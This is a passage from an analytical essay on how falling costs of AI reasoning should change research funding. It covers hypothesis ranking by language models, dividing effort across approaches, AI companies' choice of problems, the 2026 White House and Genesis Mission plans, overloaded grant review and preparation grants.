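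If AlphaFold steers laboratories toward familiar proteins, the effect could reinforce itself, because the structures that laboratories deposit now will train later models. Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory gets little reward for solving the structure of a protein unlike the known ones when the main value of that structure is to improve the next AlphaFold. The extra follow-up structures are useful training data too, but they add information about proteins that are already familiar.

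### Whether AI can choose good questions

If AI could judge which ideas are worth pursuing, researchers could ask it to correct some of these biases. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) tested a small part of this ability in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* They gave models the background and research question from each of 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines, along with the paper's real hypothesis mixed in with 15 wrong ones. Random guessing would put the real one first 6.25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so 16.6% of the time.

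Measuring how much probability a model gave to the words of each hypothesis, given the background, worked better than asking the model to judge the hypotheses. Across seven smaller models, this method ranked the real hypothesis first 33% of the time. The best result was 53%, from one of the smallest models, but the researchers picked it from 14 combinations after seeing the scores.

The paper also reports that GPT-5 ranked the real hypothesis above a wrong one in 37% of pairs, which is better than the roughly 27% expected from random guessing. Chance is below 50% here because GPT-5 named only its top five hypotheses, and the scoring put the real one last whenever it wasn't among them. Rajwal and colleagues used only one prompt, and newer models may do better.

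A larger problem with using such scores to set priorities is that the test measures how well they identify the hypothesis researchers pursued, which may not be the one they should have pursued. The real hypotheses may also have scored well because experts wrote them more fluently. A method that rewards predictable wording will tend to rank surprising ideas low. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. A model trained on the literature of the time would probably have given his finding a low score, and many crystallographers rejected it for years. Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

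AI also has to find ideas before anyone can rank them. *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination* (Pal, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to answer open-ended questions about materials by building a network of concepts and looking for patterns in it. Their answers were two to three times as varied as those of the base models. The team also ran the 2,000-round search that DeBardeleben cites. New concepts stopped getting further from the starting point after a few hundred rounds, but the number of distinct concepts kept rising, and the system found more links between distant ones.

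Such links can be valuable, as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture showed. But if a search stops finding new ideas after about 300 rounds, a budget of 2,000 rounds could instead cover six searches from different starting points. Some of the money might be better still spent on an experiment, which can produce facts that can't be reached by combining existing concepts.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that designed neural networks. In the later phases of the project, every proposal extended the best design so far. The agent never went back to an abandoned line of work, even during long periods without progress, and after a bold idea failed it made several cautious proposals in a row. People often behave this way to protect their careers, but an agent doesn't have that reason, and its operators could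 make it restart from an abandoned design every so often.

*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes an attempt to train agents on their experience of developing and testing hypotheses, so that they make better choices later. This approach is more promising in fields where results come quickly than in medicine, where an agent might wait ten years to learn whether it had chosen a good question.

### Dividing effort among approaches

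Even a perfect ranking of ideas wouldn't show how to divide people among them. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that a scientific community may do best when some members work on an approach they themselves think is less likely to succeed. If everyone takes the most promising approach and it fails, nobody will have tried the alternative.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten groups want to solve a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being sound and approach B has a 30% chance, independently of A. A group working on a sound approach has a 40% chance of solving the problem.

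| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance that at least one group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 64% |
| 6 | 4 | 68% |
| 0 | 10 | 30% |

If each group wants the best chance of finding a solution itself, all ten will choose A. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can improve this division of effort, because a crowded approach offers each person a smaller share. In 2003 Michael Strevens defended the priority rule, which gives all the credit to the first to make a discovery. He argued that the rule suits society because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. In the example, if every successful group is equally likely to be first, one group can improve its chance of getting the credit by moving to B, but a second can't. Competition for credit therefore raises the overall chance of success from 60% to 64%, though not to the best possible 68%.

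Agents don't need credit to take an unpopular approach, because their operator can assign them to it. Cheap thinking also makes the second approach more important. If 1,000 agents work on each approach, making independent attempts at the same 40% chance, the problem gets solved if either approach is sound. The chance of that is 72%. If all 2,000 agents work on A, the chance stays at 60%.

Projects that look unrelated can also fail together. If a funder backs 20 independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one will succeed. Now suppose that all 20 depend on one assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 20% chance overall, and the average number of successes is still four, but the chance of getting at least one falls to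 50%. A reviewer who assesses the projects one at a time could score each of them correctly and miss this shared risk.

DeBardeleben compares this with genetic algorithms, programs that breed better solutions by repeatedly selecting the best of a population. If they select too strictly at the start, they lose the variety they need later. He suggests giving a problem to several models that start with different assumptions or methods.

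Buying models from different companies may add less variety than it seems to. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged on similar ideas. They suspect that training on human ratings is one cause, because it rewards answers the raters find familiar. Pal and colleagues got more variety from their models, which suggests that different training can partly reverse the convergence. A funder can also ask for variety directly, by telling one group of agents to assume that the accepted theory is wrong.

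### Who chooses where the largest bursts go

The few companies that own the strongest models decide which questions get the most agents. OpenAI, for example, picked the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour. A public funder normally has to invite proposals, consult reviewers and explain its decision. These steps make it slower and often more cautious, but they also let outsiders object.

AI companies have commercial reasons to prefer problems that are famous and easy to check. Proving a well-known conjecture is good publicity for a model. A better method of planning flood defences for poor countries might do far more good, but it would attract less attention, and it would take years to confirm that it worked.

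Many foundations could afford the Navier–Stokes run at public prices, but OpenAI used an internal model that they couldn't buy. If public models catch up within months, the company mainly controls who gets the first attempt. That matters a great deal for a famous problem, which only one team can be first to solve, but much less for a neglected question, which will probably still be open when the public model arrives.

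A company's choice can also help a whole field. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* quotes Ryan Hill on how Google DeepMind ran AlphaFold on every known protein and published the results online. Biologists could then study proteins that no company had a commercial interest in. If DeepMind had released predictions only for likely drug targets, much of the later research would probably have gone to those proteins.

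Several companies should produce more variety than one, since each can back a different problem. But the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever solves a problem first, can attract rivals to the same problem, and two groups were working on Navier–Stokes at once.

AI companies could gain a less visible influence if funders start using the companies' models to rank proposals. Suppose an unusual proposal is sent to five funders and has a 50% chance with each. If the funders judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 97%. If they all use the same model with the same instructions, they will all give the same answer, and that chance falls to 50%. Human panels share tastes too, so the real difference would be smaller.

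## What funders have changed and what they are advised to change

Some governments and foundations have changed their research budgets or rules because of AI, and many others have been advised to. Whether a change makes sense depends partly on whether it pays for thinking, data, laboratories, review capacity or institutional reform, because only thinking is quickly getting cheaper.

### The White House plan

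On 21 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, published a plan for changing how the US government funds research. The White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026) predicts, much as Amodei does, that experiments, physical processes and institutions will limit what AI can do for science. Kratsios adds that producing research has become exponentially cheaper but verifying it hasn't.

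Kratsios wants the government to favour individual scientists over "legacy institutions", mainly established universities. Most of his plan is advice, but the full version, *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), includes a memo that gave every agency with a research budget of $3 billion or more 90 days, until 19 October, to submit a plan for changing how it awards money.

The memo suggests "fast grants", which would have applications of a few pages and a decision within a month. It also suggests grants that last at least five years, with all the money set aside at the start. "Golden tickets" would let one reviewer recommend an unusual proposal that a panel might reject. The memo also advises agencies to draw up "gap maps", which compare the work they fund with the unsolved problems in their fields. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that part of the National Science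 Foundation (NSF) is already trying golden tickets.

These are all institutional reforms, which don't get cheaper on their own. Fast grants also suit a period of falling prices. Some federal grants take nearly two years from application to award. If the price of AI thinking falls 13-fold a year, an analysis that costs $100,000 when a scientist applies will cost about $600 two years later.

The memo also tells agencies to give more of their 2028 budgets to the physical sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science. Kratsios argues that the physical sciences have lost ground for years, while most of the growth in civilian research money went to the life sciences. But the memo's list includes complexity theory and other subjects in which OpenAI published results eleven weeks later that had cost perhaps a few hundred dollars each. If agencies use the extra money to pay people to prove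 theorems, they will be buying something that is already getting cheap. Materials science and plasma physics, also on the list, still need expensive equipment.

### Five billion dollars and a smaller total

The next day the government announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme begun in November 2025 that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says the Department of Energy has selected 278 projects, but doesn't break down the dollar total. According to UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), the "commitments" include datasets, facilities and future funding opportunities as well as research awards, so not all of the total is new grants.

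The $5 billion pledge does not add to the science budget. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. On the day of the announcement, Kratsios told a House committee that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. Senators who write the spending bills have proposed modest increases for NSF and for science at NASA, but the House version differs. Current funding runs out on 11 December.

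Under the Genesis Mission, NASA and the Department of Energy will use AI to analyse more than 150 petabytes of existing space data. This project mostly pays for AI thinking, and most of the analysis can wait for cheaper models unless the results would guide an upcoming mission. Other Genesis projects will combine scattered records on childhood cancers or build laboratories that run experiments autonomously. NSF is putting an initial $380 million into "cloud laboratories", which scientists can operate remotely. Spending on records and laboratories makes more sense than spending on analysis, because data and laboratory time remain scarce.

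Universities have the most to lose from Kratsios's proposals on overheads, the payments that cover buildings, maintenance and administration. McKenzie explains that at a 50% rate, an institution can receive up to 50 cents for each eligible dollar of direct research costs. Kratsios says that effective rates average more than 40% at institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), though they often accept 10% to 15% from private funders. In February 2025 NIH tried to cap its rate at 15%. University associations sued, arguing that the cut would damage research, and a federal court blocked the cap.

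On a grant with $1 million of eligible costs, cutting the indirect cost rate from 50% to 15% would take $350,000 from the university. That money pays for administrators whose paperwork AI could do, but also for laboratory buildings, safety officers and ethics boards, which become more valuable when AI can do much of the thinking. Kratsios wants to redirect the savings to scientific infrastructure. That would answer part of the universities' objection, but only if the money reached the laboratories that lost it.

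The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which proposals get federal money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised it. Kratsios told the committee that fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF would continue to award grants on merit. When lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he didn't know the details.

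Robertson and Young (2026), in *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*, call the wider plan a serious reimagining of American science. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that, together with the administration's other actions, the plan weakens independence and accountability. Both reactions are reasonable, because a rule that lets one official overrule a panel can be used to rescue an unusual idea or to reward a political ally.

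### Britain, the European Union and Biohub

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has divided about £38.6 billion over four years into four "buckets": curiosity-driven research, government priorities, support for companies, and shared needs such as facilities and skills. Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) describes both a move towards fewer, larger investments and protests over subjects from research culture to radio telescopes. The buckets sort spending by purpose, so they don't show whether UKRI is increasing its spending on thinking or on equipment such as telescopes.

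The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a smaller British funder of risky projects, invited proposals for "AI scientists" that can plan and run laboratory experiments, and received 245. It doubled its planned budget and gave 12 teams about £500,000 each for nine months. Short grants are sensible here because the software may be out of date within a year or two.

In June 2025 the British government also promised up to £8 million for OpenBind, a project to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Its founders aim to collect 20 times as much of this data as researchers had gathered in the previous 50 years. In late 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot to bring together computing, data and researchers for AI in science. It also announced €600 million to give scientists more computing power.

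Among large philanthropies, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has changed its priorities most visibly. It used to spend heavily on education and social causes as well as science. In November 2025 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan made Biohub, their network of biology institutes, its main focus, with a budget of about $1 billion a year. They said AI might make it possible to cure or prevent all diseases much sooner than they had expected. The initiative was already withdrawing from social advocacy, so AI probably wasn't the only reason for the change.

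| Programme | Sum | Main inputs | Were they already getting cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion in commitments | AI, computing, data and laboratories | AI yes, data and laboratories much less |
| NSF cloud laboratories | $380 million at first | Laboratories | Not much |
| ARIA's AI scientists | About £6 million | AI software and robotic experiments | Software yes, experiments not much |
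| OpenBind | Up to £8 million | Data | Not much |
| RAISE and EU computing | €107 million and €600 million | Mostly computing and skilled people | Computing partly, people no |
| Biohub | About $1 billion a year | Computing and measurements of cells | Computing partly, measurements more slowly |

The price of a given piece of AI reasoning is falling much faster than the price of an hour on a computer chip, because much of the fall comes from better models. The EU's computing funds are therefore better spent on scientists who run simulations or train their own models than on those who could rent a finished model.

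### More applications than reviewers can read

In 2025 the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for postdoctoral researchers received 17,058 applications, up 65% from 10,360 the year before. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that about 5% of proposals now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. If those shares apply to these two years, the number of proposals that met the threshold rose from about 8,300 to 16,200. The budget paid for about 1,600 fellowships.

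The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but cuts to American science may also have sent more applicants to Europe. If three reviewers each spent four hours on every application, reviewing the 2025 round would take about 205,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of full-time work.

A study of US federal grant proposals suggests that AI is changing their content too. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that language model use rose sharply after late 2022, and that proposals soon split into those with little sign of AI and those with a lot. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, the researchers warn that AI could pull proposals towards work that agencies already fund. Proposals with more AI writing did better at NIH, though this is only a correlation.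 Applicants therefore have a reason to use AI even if it makes proposals less varied overall.

Funders have mostly responded by limiting applications. NIH allows each scientist six a year, a rule it announced in 2025 after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also won't accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, though AI's role is hard to prove. At the European Research Council, which awards large grants for ambitious projects, some panels have more than 250 applications. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, Munger quotes the council's conclusion that the only remedy left is to reduce the number of applications, and mocks the council because its explanation of the problem never mentions AI.

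The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) recommends a lottery among good proposals, which would save the effort of ranking them. A lottery works best when scores are so close that the ranking is mostly noise. But it rewards people for entering often. If each entry has a one-in-ten chance of winning a €200,000 grant, an extra entry is worth about €20,000 to the applicant, and AI might write it for a few euros. A lottery therefore needs a limit on entries per person.

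AI can make reviewing proposals cheaper. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that, in one funder's test of its own process, AI-supported decisions were as good as human reviewers' at a tenth of the cost. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) altered six British proposals to see whether AI reviewers would notice the changes. This is a good kind of test, but the sample was small. Even with perfect review, a funder with 16,200 good proposals and money for 1,600 would have to reject most of them.

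Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who study and manage research in London, would have funders rely less on written proposals. They fear that AI will improve weak applications but not the best ones, and that AI reviewers will then judge them. They would instead assess the researchers and their past performance, according to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*. Past performance is harder to fake, but assessing it favours people who have already received funding.

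### Paying for the groundwork

In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset, agreed measure or partner organisation, and getting these in place could take a year. A second researcher wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data, measures and early results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels always decide this way, nobody will study the smaller language properly.

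Small differences in early review scores can affect a scientist's funding for years. Trattner and LaRosa cite a study of young Dutch scientists who scored just above or just below a funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below, partly because some who missed the cut-off stopped applying. The study didn't find that better research explained the gap.

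Trattner and LaRosa therefore propose small preparation grants for worthwhile questions that can't yet compete. Funders would judge these grants by how much uncertainty they resolve. Trattner and LaRosa also want universities to support such questions and account for the research that results. As a way to find neglected questions, they point to the James Lind Alliance, a British group in which patients, carers and clinicians choose priorities for health research.

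An invented example shows how this could pay off. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would be worth $3 million, but there is only a 20% chance that anyone can collect the data it needs. Its expected value is $600,000, less than its cost, so a panel should reject it. If a $50,000 preparation grant can first show whether the data are obtainable, the funder will pay for the full project only one time in five. The expected cost drops to $250,000, while the expected value stays at $600,000. The preparation grant is worth making even though, four times out of five, it will show that the data can't be collected.

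Funders should spend mainly on what AI can't supply. A model can search the literature and write the software for the news study cheaply, but the researcher still needs speakers of the language and a newsroom willing to share its records.

Preparation grants also need follow-on funding. Shafer and Aswani have used similar grants to build datasets and publish papers. But in *The False Hope of Pilot Grants in a Politicized Era* (2026), they point out that these grants often exclude researchers' salaries, and that political changes have made later federal funding much less certain. If only one in ten of the feasible projects in the example then got the full $1 million, the preparation grant's expected value would fall to $60,000 and its expected cost to $70,000, so it would no longer be worthwhile. A funder can avoid this by reserving money for projects that prove feasible.

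### Five recommendations and the case against them

Advisers most often recommend shared datasets and automated laboratories. The growing use of open biological data supports this advice, and a dataset stays useful to people even if AI progress slows. But a funder can pay for an archive that nobody needs, or for robots that can do only short, standard experiments. Kratsios reports that scientists spend months getting instruments from different makers to work together. A funder can reduce the risk by starting with a question that several groups want to answer, and by paying for maintenance as well as construction.

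Reforming trials and review may cost less and help many projects at once. Kratsios suggests prizes for people who replicate or disprove influential papers, and NIH has started a replication programme. Hasty reform could remove protections for patients or unknown applicants along with the paperwork. Faster review also achieves little if there aren't enough patients or hospital staff for the approved trials. Pilot schemes can measure both problems before an agency changes all its rules.

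DeBardeleben advises reserving capacity for experiments that could overturn a programme's assumptions. A small reserve can prevent a much larger waste. Suppose a programme has 100 days on an instrument, and a five-day test would show whether its main assumption is true. If the assumption is false, the test frees the other 95 days. The test is worth running if the chance of a false assumption is more than about 5%. But a real test is rarely so conclusive, and scientists may relabel ordinary projects to get the reserved time. Asking them to state beforehand which result would make them stop would expose some of this relabelling.

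Computing grants for public-interest problems could counter AI companies' preference for famous problems. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) notes that access to computing affects who can take part in AI-based research, and that universities already have to ration it. One objection is that these grants buy computing while its price is falling and pass public money to some of the world's richest companies. Tech Policy Press' *OSTP vision for science is a golden age for corporations* makes a related complaint about the White House plan. Short-term credits for bursts of work on particular questions are therefore better than five years of computing at today's prices. Early access to a company's unreleased models might be worth more than either.

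A fifth recommendation is to prepare institutions for rapid technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that some decisions can't wait for better AI supports this. A funder might pay for emergency plans, or train officials to use AI advice before they need it. This costs little compared with a laboratory. But it is hard to tell whether such preparation worked, and funders could spend a lot of money on conferences about the future. They can defend a grant more easily if they can name the decision it will help with, who will make that decision and the likely date.

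### If the forecast is wrong

All of this advice depends to some extent on the forecast that AI thinking will keep getting cheaper, and models might stop improving in the fields a funder cares about. Suppose a funder moves $20 million from researchers' salaries to datasets and laboratories. The change produces $10 million more in benefits than the old budget would have if the forecast is right, and $15 million less if it is wrong. The funder should make the move only if it is more than 60% confident in the forecast.

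Now suppose the funder moves the money in stages, checks the results after a year, and can reverse the change after losing only $3 million. If going slowly doesn't reduce the possible gain, the move is worthwhile at any confidence above 23%. In practice going slowly will reduce the gain somewhat, but the funder can still act when it is only about half confident in the forecast.

A funder can stop buying computing within months and lend an unused laboratory to another group, but doctoral training is much harder to restart once it has been cut. If a university admits no doctoral students in 2027, it will have no new scientists from that intake in 2032, and some of the people who could have taught them will have left.
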